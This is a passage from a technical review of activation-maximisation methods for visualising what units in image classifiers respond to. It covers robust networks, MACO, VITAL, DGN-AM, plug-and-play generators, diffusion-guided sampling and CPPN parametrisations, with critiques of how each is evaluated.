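Several techniques, such as enlarging the image gradually during the ascent or concentrating changes near the centre, encourage a single coherent object. Nguyen and colleagues judge that these techniques help somewhat, but they add more settings to choose and the images remain far from realistic.

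### Networks trained to resist small changes

The remedies so far change the search. Changing how the network is trained can also reduce the noise. In adversarial training, an attacker alters each training image, within a small limit ε, to make the network's error as large as possible. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

E[max_{‖δ‖≤ε} loss(x + δ)],

the average error on the altered images.

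In the example with a coarse and a fine contrast, an attacker who can move the two contrasts by a total distance of 0.2 can easily reverse a typical fine contrast of 1/17. This attack lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92% to 16%. The linear classifier that does best under the attack gives the coarse contrast 3.3 times the weight of the fine one. Its accuracy is 79% under attack and 85% without it. Gradient ascent on this classifier's score produces mostly coarse contrast, without any prior on the image.

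Something similar happens in deep networks. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that the features of adversarially trained networks can be visualised directly, so plain gradient ascent on the pixels can give recognisable images. An image can also be approximately reconstructed from the network's representation of it. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to impose a prior on what the network learns, so the prior is in the network rather than in the search.

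Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its strides or pooling. If the noise largely disappears, the architecture alone cannot have caused it. Much of the noise must arise because ordinary networks learn to respond strongly to fine patterns that people barely notice. A prior that removes these patterns makes the image clearer but hides a real property of the unit.

A clear image from a robust network is not evidence about an ordinary network, because the two have different weights and may rely on different features.

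### MACO: fixed strengths, free phases

Rescaling makes high frequencies grow more slowly but does not stop them, and the MACO paper suggests that in very deep networks they eventually take over. MACO rules this out because, as described earlier, it fixes the strengths and adjusts only the phases. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r holds the average strengths measured over a set of photographs such as ImageNet, and φ holds the phases, which determine where the crests of each wave fall. This halves the number of values to adjust. The method relies on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from the phases.

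A MACO run takes 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0. Each step applies only two random transformations. One adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and the other enlarges a crop averaging 25% of the image. MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the whole run and makes areas with small averages transparent, so only the regions that mattered to the search remain visible.

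The paper compared 500 class images per method on three networks. Its FID score measures how far the synthesised images are from photographs of the same class in another network's feature space, so lower is closer. For a ResNet, FID was 313 for MACO, 318 for rescaled frequencies and 346 for plain pixels; for a vision transformer, it was 242, 258 and 269. Six other classifiers also recognised more of the MACO images, 48% to 97% depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20% to 64% of those from rescaled frequencies.

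These scores measure resemblance to photographs, and some of MACO's advantage comes from giving every image the average frequency strengths of photographs. Much of the rest comes from the transformations. On FlexiViT, fixed strengths without crops, noise or the transparency mask had an FID of 325, slightly worse than the 313 for rescaled frequencies without transformations. When each method used its own transformations, and MACO also used the mask, FID improved to 211 for MACO and 259 for rescaled frequencies. The crops and noise also lowered MACO's class score from 11.7 to about 5, so the images that looked most like photographs did not activate the unit most.

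A deeper limitation, which the MACO paper acknowledges, is that an image may need frequency content unlike that of photographs to reveal a misleading feature that a network relies on, and such an image would score worse.

### VITAL: matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) keeps the pixel parametrisation but changes the objective from maximising the activation to matching the distribution of activations that a set of real images produces inside the network.

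For a class, the reference set is 50 random training images of that class. For a unit inside the network, it is the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the reference images through the network and record the activations of each channel in a few layers, usually five for a class.
2. For each image and channel, sort the activations over all positions by size.
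3. Average the sorted lists across the reference images.
4. Do the same sorting for the synthesised image, and adjust its pixels to reduce the mean squared difference between its lists and the reference lists.

Suppose the averaged reference list for a channel with four positions is 0, 0, 1, 3. A synthesised image whose activations are 3 everywhere has a loss of (9 + 9 + 4 + 0)/4 = 5.5, so filling the frame with copies of a part no longer helps. An image with activations 1, 0, 3, 0 has zero loss, as does any other arrangement of these values, because the lists record how much of a pattern there is but not where it is. This fits the failures Görgün and colleagues report, including an unrealistic Persian cat and unclear images for complicated scenes such as an ambulance.

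Matching activations alone would also copy irrelevant background. If most photographs of birds contain grass, the image for a beak detector would contain grass too. For units inside the network, the method therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the score by passing the response back through the network and dividing it among the earlier activations.

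When Görgün and colleagues applied relevance scores to a class output, the image for "agaric", a type of mushroom, kept only the cap and the colour of its spore print. They leave the scores out for classes by default because people find a whole mushroom easier to understand. This supports the idea that the network relies mainly on parts for some classes. It also suggests that some of the whole objects in VITAL's class images come from the photographs rather than from the features the network relies on.

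The search uses random shifts, weak penalties on total variation and ‖x‖², and Adam at a learning rate of 1.0. A class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and an image for a unit inside the network takes two to three minutes. Each pair of figures in the comparison below gives the share of images that the visualised network assigned to the intended class, followed by the share that CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, assigned to it. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations, works only for classes and does not work on vision transformers.

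| Images | ResNet-50: same network / CLIP | ViT-L-32: same network / CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – / 69% | – / 66% |
| Rescaled frequencies | 21% / 7% | 17% / 10% |
| MACO | 29% / 13% | 25% / 18% |
| DeepInversion | 100% / 30% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% / 67% | 90% / 56% |

The method nearly guarantees the 99.9% for ResNet-50. The class scores depend only on each channel's average in the last layer, and a sorted list determines that average. An image that matched the reference lists exactly would therefore get the average class scores of the reference photographs. The search does not use CLIP, so CLIP's results are better evidence that the images are recognisable.

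The figures for MACO are surprisingly low, because in its own paper other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images from a ResNet. The two studies used different ResNets, and the new comparison used images 224 pixels wide instead of 512. Görgün and colleagues also gave the rescaled-frequency search MACO's crops instead of the 2017 transformations. The network received enlarged crops during the ascent but the whole image in the test, where every pattern was smaller. This may explain part of the poor result and some of the repetition in both sets of images. VITAL used no such crops, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of matching distributions.

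A similar doubt applies to units inside the network. Across 90 units in ResNet-50, the MACO and rescaled-frequency images activated the unit less on average than the 50 photographs that activated it most, while VITAL's images activated it slightly more. When optimised images activate a unit less than existing photographs do, the search has probably converged poorly or maximised something different from what the test measured.

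VITAL also depends heavily on its reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 67% to 47%, although ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of the results correctly. With randomly chosen photographs as references, the images lost their coherence. This dependence places VITAL close to dataset examples on the 2017 spectrum of regularisation. It also reintroduces the problem that synthesis was meant to solve, since a feature may appear in the image because the photographs share it, whether or not the unit responds to it. Relevance scores reduce this risk to the extent that they measure a unit's inputs correctly.

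### Maximum and typical images

In the newest comparison, Zhou and colleagues question whether maximising is the right goal. They argue that even under a perfect model of photographs, the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. For example, an image's 150,528 values could be drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable image would be uniform grey, with a norm of 0, but almost every image drawn from this distribution would have a norm close to 388 and look like static. Similarly, an image that maximises an activation plus a prior may be extreme and unlike anything the network normally receives.

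One proposal is to draw images from the distribution q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βa(x)), where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, a(x) is the activation and β sets its weight. In practice, a diffusion model approximates p(x) by turning noise into an image over many steps, and the gradient of the activation steers each step. This method replaces the pixel search with a learned prior and takes more time and memory.

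Zhou and colleagues tested 100 features of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and tuned every method to reach a similar activation. The average was 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for the diffusion method. MACO's images often contained high-frequency artefacts, even though it fixes the strength of every frequency. Fixing the strengths limits the total energy at each frequency but not where in the image it appears, so the phases can still concentrate fine detail into small, intense patterns. On an automatic measure of image quality, MACO scored 0.42 and the diffusion method 0.58, and four human raters also found the diffusion images easier to interpret. The quality score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model trained on photographs will produce natural-looking images for almost any unit. Zhou and colleagues concede that such a model may miss unnatural patterns that matter to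 the network.

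## Optimising the code of a generator network

The diffusion model in that comparison is a recent successor to the generator network. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues made the generator parametrisation work for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a method called deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM).

### A generator that runs a classifier backwards

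At its layer fc6, CaffeNet describes a photograph with 4,096 numbers. The generator does the reverse: given 4,096 such numbers, it returns a colour image, which at CaffeNet's input size of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator in earlier work. For each photograph x, the training goes through these steps:

1. CaffeNet computes the photograph's fc6 code, h.
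2. The generator G turns the code into an image, G(h).
3. A third network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that G(h) is a real photograph.
4. The generator's weights change slightly, so as to reduce

‖G(h) − x‖² + ‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − log D(G(h)),

where C gives CaffeNet's activations in pool5, the layer just before fc6. CaffeNet's own weights stay fixed, while the discriminator keeps learning to tell photographs from the generator's images.

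The first term compares pixels, and on its own it favours blurry images. Suppose half the photographs with a certain code have a white pixel (1) at some spot and the other half have a black one (0). The squared error is then smallest for mid-grey (0.5), although none of the photographs is grey at that spot. The discriminator can learn to recognise such averaged images, so the third term pushes the generator towards sharp ones. The second term makes the image resemble the photograph in its features as well as its pixels.

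The generator is trained with a discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), but each of its training codes comes from a photograph that it learns to reproduce. An ordinary GAN instead receives random numbers from a fixed distribution, so anyone can get a new image by drawing new numbers. Here, nothing in the training controls how the codes are distributed, so there is no standard way to draw a new code and no formula for how plausible a given code is. One of the NIPS referees for *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) worried in a published report that readers would assume "it's just a GAN". They would then miss the link between the generator and CaffeNet, which is central to many of the results.

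### Ascent through two networks

DGN-AM searches for the code y that maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005.

The optimisation starts from a random code. At each step, the generator produces an image from the code, and the network under study computes the unit's activation for that image. Backpropagation through both networks gives the gradient of the activation with respect to the code, and gradient ascent updates the code while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

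After each step, the method clips every number in the code to the range from 0 to 3σ. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 ends in a ReLU, which never outputs negative values. To set the upper limit, Nguyen and colleagues ran validation photographs through CaffeNet and measured σ, the standard deviation of each number. Without a limit, the ascent could push the code to values that no photograph produces, and the generator was not trained on such codes. Clipping improved the images substantially, though Nguyen and colleagues call it a primitive prior. Clipping limits each of the 4,096 numbers separately, so it still allows combinations that no photograph produces.

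They also tried generators that invert other layers of CaffeNet. Optimising codes for the third and fifth convolutional layers mostly produced repeated fragments, while codes for fc6 and fc7 produced coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best images. This is surprising at first, because generators for the lower layers reproduce photographs much more accurately.

The explanation may be that reproducing a photograph and creating a new image are different tasks. When a convolutional code comes from a photograph, its thousands of local features already fit together. Gradient ascent has to create these features from scratch, and each affects only a small area, so nothing determines how many robins, for example, the picture should contain. In fc6, every number depends on the whole image and can help to encode the number, position and size of objects, so one step in the code can change an entire object.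 Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that convolutional codes may be harder to optimise because they contain many more numbers.

In their view, the whole objects show that even the last layer of a classifier captures global structure, not only distinctive parts. This conclusion holds only if the structure comes from the classifier rather than the generator.

### Choosing images by how they look

Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of λ, learning rate and number of steps, and kept the settings that produced the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

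A NIPS referee saw a serious problem here. Activation maximisation is supposed to be informative because it finds what drives a unit most. If recognisability is unrelated to activation, a more recognisable image is not obviously better evidence about the unit. Older, less constrained methods might even reach higher activations with images that nobody can interpret. The referee had asked about this but got no answer. The referee also mentioned an experiment on a grasshopper's auditory neuron, whose preferred sound was unlike anything in the animal's natural environment.

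The objection is right about the measure of success, but the images still have value. An image that activates a unit strongly shows something the unit responds to, even if a stronger image exists, and people can learn more from an image they recognise. But selecting settings by appearance adds the researchers' idea of a good picture as a further prior. Here too, printing the activations would help, and including those for ordinary photographs would show how much response was lost by selecting for appearance.

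Another referee asked what the method offers over picking the photographs that activate a unit most, and a third asked how far it merely retrieves slightly altered training images. To check for copying, Nguyen and colleagues searched the training photographs of the same class for the closest match to each synthesised image, both in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of memorised images, although the synthesised images were often very similar in kind to the top dataset examples.

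### Networks other than CaffeNet

Training a generator takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to know whether one generator works for many networks. The fc6 generator worked well for an AlexNet trained to classify 2.5 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, a network with almost the same architecture as CaffeNet. It produced images of ballrooms and jail cells, although it was trained on ImageNet photographs. Its images for a network that recognises 101 human actions in video frames were decent but less sharp. That network had a heavily modified architecture, and its training data showed people doing things, whereas ImageNet mostly shows objects, so either difference could be responsible.

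The images were worse for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, than for CaffeNet, and worse still for ResNet-50. All three networks were trained on the same photographs, so the data cannot explain the decline. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator works best for architectures close to the one it inverts, or that gradients pass less well through deeper networks. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are both deeper than CaffeNet and less like it, so their results do not separate the two explanations. Training a new generator to invert ResNet-50, then using it on both ResNet-50 and CaffeNet, would help to separate them. If ResNet-50's images improved and CaffeNet's got worse, the match between generator and network would be the likely cause.

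The decline also makes comparisons between networks unreliable. If ResNet-50 yields a blurred image and CaffeNet a crisp one, the difference may be due more to the generator than to what the two networks have learned.

For hidden units in CaffeNet, DGN-AM and the earlier method that starts from averaged photographs often suggested the same feature. DGN-AM produced more realistic colours and textures, but it drew the faces of people and animals badly. A referee found the images for intermediate layers equally hard to interpret with either method. In the network trained on places, DGN-AM images generally matched the labels people had given to the parts of photographs that activated each unit. They also showed that a unit labelled as a television screen detector responded to people on television.

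### The prior or the unit?

The main objection to DGN-AM is that its images may show what the generator tends to produce rather than what the unit responds to. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues accept that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading images.

Optimising a generator's code can add features to the image that the unit ignores. Suppose that an image has only two properties, an amount of lawn mower, m, and an amount of grass, g, and that a generator with two code numbers produces m = z₁ and g = 0.8z₁ + z₂. Raising z₁ adds a mower along with the grass that usually surrounds it, while raising z₂ adds only grass. If a unit responds only to mowers, so that its activation is a = m, its gradient with respect to the code is (1, 0). Gradient ascent therefore raises only z₁, and the image gains 0.8 units of grass for every unit of mower.

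The 2016 paper reasons about this case as in the earlier example of the bird on a branch. It argues that grass in an image synthesised for the "lawn mower" class makes it more likely that the unit has learned to attend to grass. This inference is much weaker with a generator than with pixels, because the generator has learned from photographs in which mowers usually stand on grass.

*Altered classes.* To test the objection, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the normal ImageNet classes. The other 1,000 contained ImageNet photographs altered in one of three ways:

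- In the first network, they cut each photograph into quarters and reassembled these in random order.
- In the second, they swapped the colour channels, so that red, green and blue became blue, red and green.
- In the third, they blurred the photographs.

They then ran DGN-AM on both halves of each network with the original generator, trained only on normal photographs. Units for normal classes often produced whole, sharp objects in realistic colours. Units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network.

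This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the generator makes everything look like a normal photograph. It also shows that the method can reveal errors in practice. If a programming mistake swapped the colour channels before pictures reached a classifier, the classifier's accuracy might not reveal the mistake, but the swapped colours would appear in the generated images.

However, this test is easier than the method's usual applications. The network had to distinguish each altered class from a normal version of the same class, so training favoured units that responded to the alteration and were suppressed by its absence. In the lawn mower example, this corresponds to a unit whose activation is lowered by grass, a = m − g. Its gradient with respect to the code is (0.2, −1), so a step changes the mower by +0.2η and the grass by −0.84η, and the lawn disappears. The image follows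 a unit's strong preferences, but the generator can still fill in features that do not affect the unit's activation. The alterations were also large and affected every photograph in a class, and the images were compared by eye, without a measurement.

The images for some classes did not show a whole object; dogs, for example, often came out as patches of fur. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) and moved the photographs that showed the object in a standard view into five new classes. They then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. Images optimised for the new classes' units showed entire buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet, while those for the original classes, which kept the remaining photographs, were partial in the same ways as before.

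The generator can therefore draw a whole terrier, so it did not cause the missing legs. In the original classes, only 2% to 18% of the photographs showed a standard view, compared with 19% to 49% in five classes that gave good whole objects. This share cannot be the full explanation, since cups failed at 18% and joysticks succeeded at 19%. The new classes were also narrow. The school bus class started from about 26 photographs, 2% of about 1,300, which Nguyen and colleagues multiplied by making altered copies. A unit trained on so few pictures may be unusually easy to visualise.

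They also trained networks on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet until these classified all their training photographs correctly. The two networks classified 20.2% and 31.5% of new photographs correctly, against 57.4% for the normal network. The images generated for these two networks were worse, as one would expect if the images reflect what the network has learned. But they were recognisable even for the network with 20.2% accuracy. Either such a network has learned more than its accuracy suggests, or the generator supplied some of what it had not learned.

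None of these tests removes the dependence on CaffeNet. For the default images, the generator was trained to invert the same network it helps to explain, and that training also compared images by the network's pool5 features. If the generator inverted CaffeNet perfectly, so that E(G(y)) = y for the part E of the network up to fc6, the class score would depend on y alone. The ascent would find fc6 features that raise the score, and the generator would illustrate them. Anything that fc6 does not record, such as the exact texture of a background, would come from the generator's training on photographs. The networks with altered classes had new weights, but the generator was still built from a network with the same architecture and similar training. For networks that differ more, the images became worse, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the altered-class test there.

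Checking a suspicious detail on real photographs gives better evidence. The 2019 survey describes using DGN-AM to search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images contained branches and trees but no birds. Nguyen and colleagues then erased the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird. This confirmed, without the generator, the error that the synthesised images had suggested. In a similar case, synthesised videos for an action-recognition network jumped abruptly from frame to frame. Shuffling the frames of real videos barely changed the network's outputs, so it was indeed ignoring their order.

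### Plug and play generative networks

DGN-AM images of a class often resemble one another. Nearly every run for cardoon, a thistle-like plant, showed a close-up of the plant against a green background, as did the nine photographs that activate the class most. Maximising a second unit at the same time gives more variety, but adding the two activations often let one unit dominate, so Nguyen and colleagues also penalised the difference between the activations. Pairing "American lobster" with "candles" then produced images of people eating lobster, and "prison" with "candles" produced a prison at night.

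Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, looked for a more general solution. They treat the task as drawing samples from a distribution instead of finding a maximum. For a class c, each step changes the image by

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c|x) + noise of standard deviation ε₃.

The first added term moves the search towards images that are more probable in general, the second moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to the class with more confidence, and the noise keeps it from settling on one image. The method gets its name because one can swap the classifier without retraining the prior.

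In this framework, plain activation maximisation leaves out the prior term (ε₁ = 0) and the noise. L2 decay replaces the image prior p(x) with a Gaussian centred on zero, and DGN-AM does the same for the prior on the code.

*Estimating the prior.* The formula needs ∇log p(x), and nobody can write down the probability of a photograph. A denoising autoencoder R can estimate the gradient without the probability itself. If it has learned to remove noise with a small variance σ²,

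∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

The restored image lies in the direction of more probable images. For example, suppose an image is a single number, and clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the true gradient of log p at x is −x. After noise with variance 0.01 is added, the best guess for the clean value behind an observed 2 is 2/1.01 = 1.980. Subtracting the observed value from this guess and dividing by the noise variance gives (1.980 − 2)/0.01 = −1.98, close to the true gradient of −2.

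When applied directly to pixels, this prior produced images that grew blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps, so Nguyen and colleagues moved the search to the fc6 code. Adding a separate denoising network for codes improved little on DGN-AM, presumably because the denoising network had learned the distribution of codes poorly.

Using the generator itself to compute the prior term worked. The generator produces an image from the code, the encoder (an AlexNet here) computes a new code from that image, and the difference between the new code and the old one serves as the prior term. A code that describes no plausible image should change in this process, because the generator has learned to produce realistic images and the encoder then encodes the image it produced.

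The version with the best images departs from the sampling theory. The formula for the prior requires a network trained to remove noise, and this version's network is not trained to do so. Nguyen and colleagues found that the round trip corrects noisy codes anyway, which makes it reasonable to use but doesn't prove that it estimates ∇log p.

The second difference is that the noise is much smaller than in the original sampling rule, where its variance is twice the step size. The settings were ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and, for the noise, ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Average fc6 activations are around 10, and 10⁻¹⁷ is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic for numbers of that size. In effect, the best version is gradient ascent with a learned prior and different starting points, and its images are not samples from a known distribution.

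The prior term seems to be the main reason the search moves between images. Without it, the search stayed on one image of a planetarium. With a small amount, it moved from one planetarium to another, and with too much, it drifted through generic images unrelated to the class. This is consistent with the form of the class term, log p(c|x). Once the classifier is nearly certain, this term is close to its maximum of 0 and its gradient almost vanishes, so even a weak prior can move the code until the confidence drops again.

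The method produces more diverse images. For "volcano", Nguyen and colleagues ran ten searches of 200 steps, discarded images with a class probability below 0.97, and displayed 400 of the rest. These images show active and dormant volcanoes with one or two peaks, above forests or glaciers, by day and by night. The method also works for hidden units. Earlier work had identified one unit in the fifth convolutional layer as a face detector. Maximising its activation produced human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets.

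In the published examples, the new method's images look much more diverse than DGN-AM's, but no measurements compare the two. An independent classifier recognised 59.6% of the new method's images, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. The images are still much less varied than the photographs, averaging 0.23 within a class on a similarity score where lower means more varied, compared with 0.10 for photographs.

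DGN-AM's images vary little and match the strongest dataset examples, while the new images are closer to a random selection from the class. The wider set is more useful for learning the range of images that activate a unit. But a probability threshold of 0.97 treats every image above it alike, so the set does not show which of the volcanoes activates the class unit most.

A learned prior does not rule out images that make no sense to people. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some searches produced unrecognisable images for which the network gave the desired caption a high score.

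### Codes of ordinary GANs

Later GANs produced much better images than the fc6 generator. BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan introduced in 2018, takes a vector of random numbers and an ImageNet class and returns an image of that class. To use it for activation maximisation, one keeps its weights fixed and adjusts the random vector by gradient ascent on the unit's activation, as in DGN-AM.

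Such a code has a known distribution, so its prior needn't be estimated. If the numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then ∇log p(z) is −z. As in the earlier example of independent pixel values, the most probable code, zero, is atypical, because a random code with 128 numbers usually has a norm close to √128, or 11.3. Holding the norm near that value keeps the search among codes like those used to train the generator.

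The researcher must also choose whether to fix the generator's class input or optimise it with the code. If the class is fixed, every image will tend to contain that kind of object, even if something else would activate the unit more strongly. Optimising the numbers that represent the class allows the search to mix classes, but the generator was not trained on such mixtures.

Ordinary GANs also tend to leave out part of their training data, so no code produces certain kinds of photograph. Nguyen and colleagues think the fc6 generator has less of this problem because it was trained to reconstruct every photograph from that photograph's own code. If a unit responds mainly to something a GAN has left out, the search will return the nearest thing the GAN can produce, and the image may still look convincing. A more realistic generator can therefore be worse for studying units. Neuroscientists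 who have used generator images to study living neurons face the same problem.

### Diffusion models as priors

There are two main ways to combine a diffusion model with activation maximisation.

The first treats the whole chain of steps from noise to image as a map x = g(z). Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein did this in *DiG-IN* (2023) with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They adjust the starting noise and the numerical representation of the text by backpropagating the classifier's gradient through all the denoising steps. In principle this is DGN-AM with a far more capable generator, so it raises the same question about details that don't affect the unit's activation.

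The other way is to steer the image while it is forming. This is how EnergyDPS works, the diffusion method that Zhou and colleagues compared with MACO. Its target is again q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βa(x)), and at each step it does the following:

1. From the current noisy image, the diffusion model predicts the finished, noise-free image.
2. The network under study computes the unit's activation for this predicted image.
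3. The diffusion model takes its normal denoising step.
4. The method adds a multiple of the gradient of that activation with respect to the noisy image, with a strength proportional to β.

The prediction in the first step matters because the network under study was trained on clean images, so its response to heavy noise would mean little. The method forms each image once, guided by the unit throughout, rather than improving a single code over repeated attempts as DGN-AM does.

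A linear unit shows how this target differs from a maximum. Let each pixel value in p be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a(x) = w·x. Then q is the same distribution with its centre moved to βw. Images drawn from q share a faint picture of the weights but otherwise vary as much as images drawn from p, so a researcher can compare several to see which features affect the unit's activation and which do not.

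Zhou and colleagues prove that a guided diffusion process can sample exactly from q, but only with a correction that depends on the unknown distribution at every noise level. EnergyDPS replaces this correction with the gradient from the predicted image, so it samples from q only approximately.

Zhou and colleagues argue that older methods bias the result through constraints that people choose, including the assumptions hidden in a smoothness penalty and the use of cut-offs. Suppose that activations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and someone collects all images with an activation above 3. Their average activation is 3.28, and 64% of them lie between 3 and 3.3, so moving the threshold slightly changes much of the collection. If the distribution is instead tilted by exp(βa) until it has the same average, only 19% of the images above 3 fall in that band. The tilted distribution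 also departs less from the original, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of 5.4 instead of 6.6.

Extreme activations can also be misleading. For one feature of DINOv3, images that activated it weakly showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only an image at the maximum would take the feature for a ball detector and not learn that it also responds weakly to court-like scenes.

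Searching only over text can also limit which images a method finds. DiffExplainer, an earlier method, searches only for a text representation that makes Stable Diffusion produce strongly activating images, so it can find only what the text input can express. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly sets of four images showed a shared concept. DiffExplainer averaged 1.95 and EnergyDPS 2.92. DEXTER, which searches over actual words, reached an activation of only 1.4 for a feature where the other methods reached about 15. *DiG-IN* also adjusts the starting noise, so this limit does not apply to it directly.

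EnergyDPS also has hand-designed parts. Zhou and colleagues reduce a feature's responses across the image to one number by adding 30% of the maximum to 70% of the average, partly because this suppresses repetitive textures. They also switch the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a chosen cap. These choices are sensible, but they influence the images, and the cap moves the method further from the distribution q.

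All four raters scored EnergyDPS higher than MACO, but three of them by only 0.13 to 0.42 points. The fourth scored it 2.55 points higher, which accounts for about three quarters of the total difference. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds and 14.6 GB of memory per image, twice the time and nearly twice the memory of MACO.

One result suggests that the diffusion model does not create the meaning by itself. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 single neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features, and had the language model GPT-5.4 rate the image sets. It scored 74% of the features above 2.5, but only 28% of the neurons. The prior was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the units.

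In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second objective that rewarded agreement with a description of a great white shark. As this objective gained influence, the content of the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against adding outside goals to the search. The warning also applies to priors, because a prior is a second objective too. If very different images activate a feature equally, the prior helps determine which of them the researcher sees.

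Zhou and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The automatic quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they conclude that a narrow prior can distort the images. But a second score hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74, and the face model still scored better than MACO on both measures (MACO scored 4.49 on the second). The features were chosen at random and few are likely to concern faces, so this result supports the earlier doubt about whether such scores are evidence of faithfulness.

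## Optimising the weights of a CPPN

Like a generator network, a CPPN can draw only some images, but it is not trained on photographs first. The number of layers, their width and the function that each neuron applies to its input determine which images it draws easily.

### From evolution to gradient ascent

Kenneth Stanley introduced CPPNs in 2007 as an abstraction of biological development, in which a short genome specifies a large body. Different neurons of a CPPN can apply different functions, some of which build regularity into the picture. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gives two examples. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror images, and passing the vertical position through a sine wave repeats the pattern from top to bottom.

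Stanley's method evolves both the weights and the structure of the network. It starts from a network without hidden neurons, changes it at random, sometimes by adding neurons or connections, and keeps the variants that score best. On the website Picbreeder, visitors instead chose the pictures they liked, and these became the parents of the next generation.

In 2018, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* kept the CPPN's structure fixed and optimised only its weights. The gradient of a unit's activation passes back through the image to these weights, much as it reaches the input code of a generator network.

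The two kinds of search can give very different results with the same kind of network. Dean and Cheney, in *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, used CPPNs to copy five target pictures and measured similarity using the features of a trained image network, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Evolution alone reached 0.44 after 200 generations and 0.50 after 6,500. When gradient descent also tuned the weights after each change in structure, the score reached 0.62 in 200 generations. The gradient passes through a trained network and then through the CPPN, much as it does in activation maximisation, although the goal here was to copy a picture.

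### The 2018 implementation

The public code from 2018 is short enough to follow completely. To draw an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it does the following:

1. It gives each pixel a position (x, y). Both coordinates run from −√3 to √3, so each has a standard deviation of about 1.
2. It passes the position through eight layers of 24 channels. Each channel computes a weighted sum s of the layer's inputs, plus a bias, and passes on two numbers, arctan(s)/0.67 and arctan²(s)/0.6. The next layer therefore receives 48 inputs, and the two constants keep their typical size near 1.
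3. It computes three weighted sums of the last 48 numbers, and a sigmoid squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. These are the red, green and blue values.

Adam then adjusts the weights at a learning rate of 0.005 for 512 steps. The code uses no penalty and none of the 2017 recipe's random transformations.

The first layer has 2 × 24 weights and 24 biases, or 72 parameters. Each of the next seven has 48 × 24 weights and 24 biases, or 1,176 per layer and 8,232 in all. The colour layer has 48 × 3 weights and 3 biases, or 147. The total is 8,451, compared with 150,528 pixel values. Small changes to the parameters can therefore move the image in at most 8,451 independent directions.

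The images are smooth because of how the CPPN uses its weights, not because it has few of them. If 8,451 numbers each controlled the strength of a fixed pattern of random speckle, every image would be speckle.

The hidden layers start with random weights, but the colour layer's weights and biases start at zero. Since the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, every run starts from the same uniform grey. The gradient can reach the hidden layers only through the colour layer's weights, which are zero, so the first step changes only the colour layer's 147 weights and biases. Adam moves each of them by about 0.005. Even if all 48 inputs at a pixel have size 1 and every change raises the pixel's value, that value goes only from 0.50 to about 0.56. The first step therefore produces a faint mixture of the 48 patterns in the random hidden layers.

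With a CPPN, a new random seed changes the map g, and with it the directions in which the image changes fastest. It doesn't change the starting image, as it would with pixels. Two CPPN runs that produce different images therefore started from the same image and followed different paths.

### Why the images are smooth

A CPPN applies the same weights at every pixel, so changing one weight changes the whole picture. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight w adds up contributions from all pixel values:

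∂a/∂w = Σ_p (∂a/∂x_p)(∂x_p/∂w)

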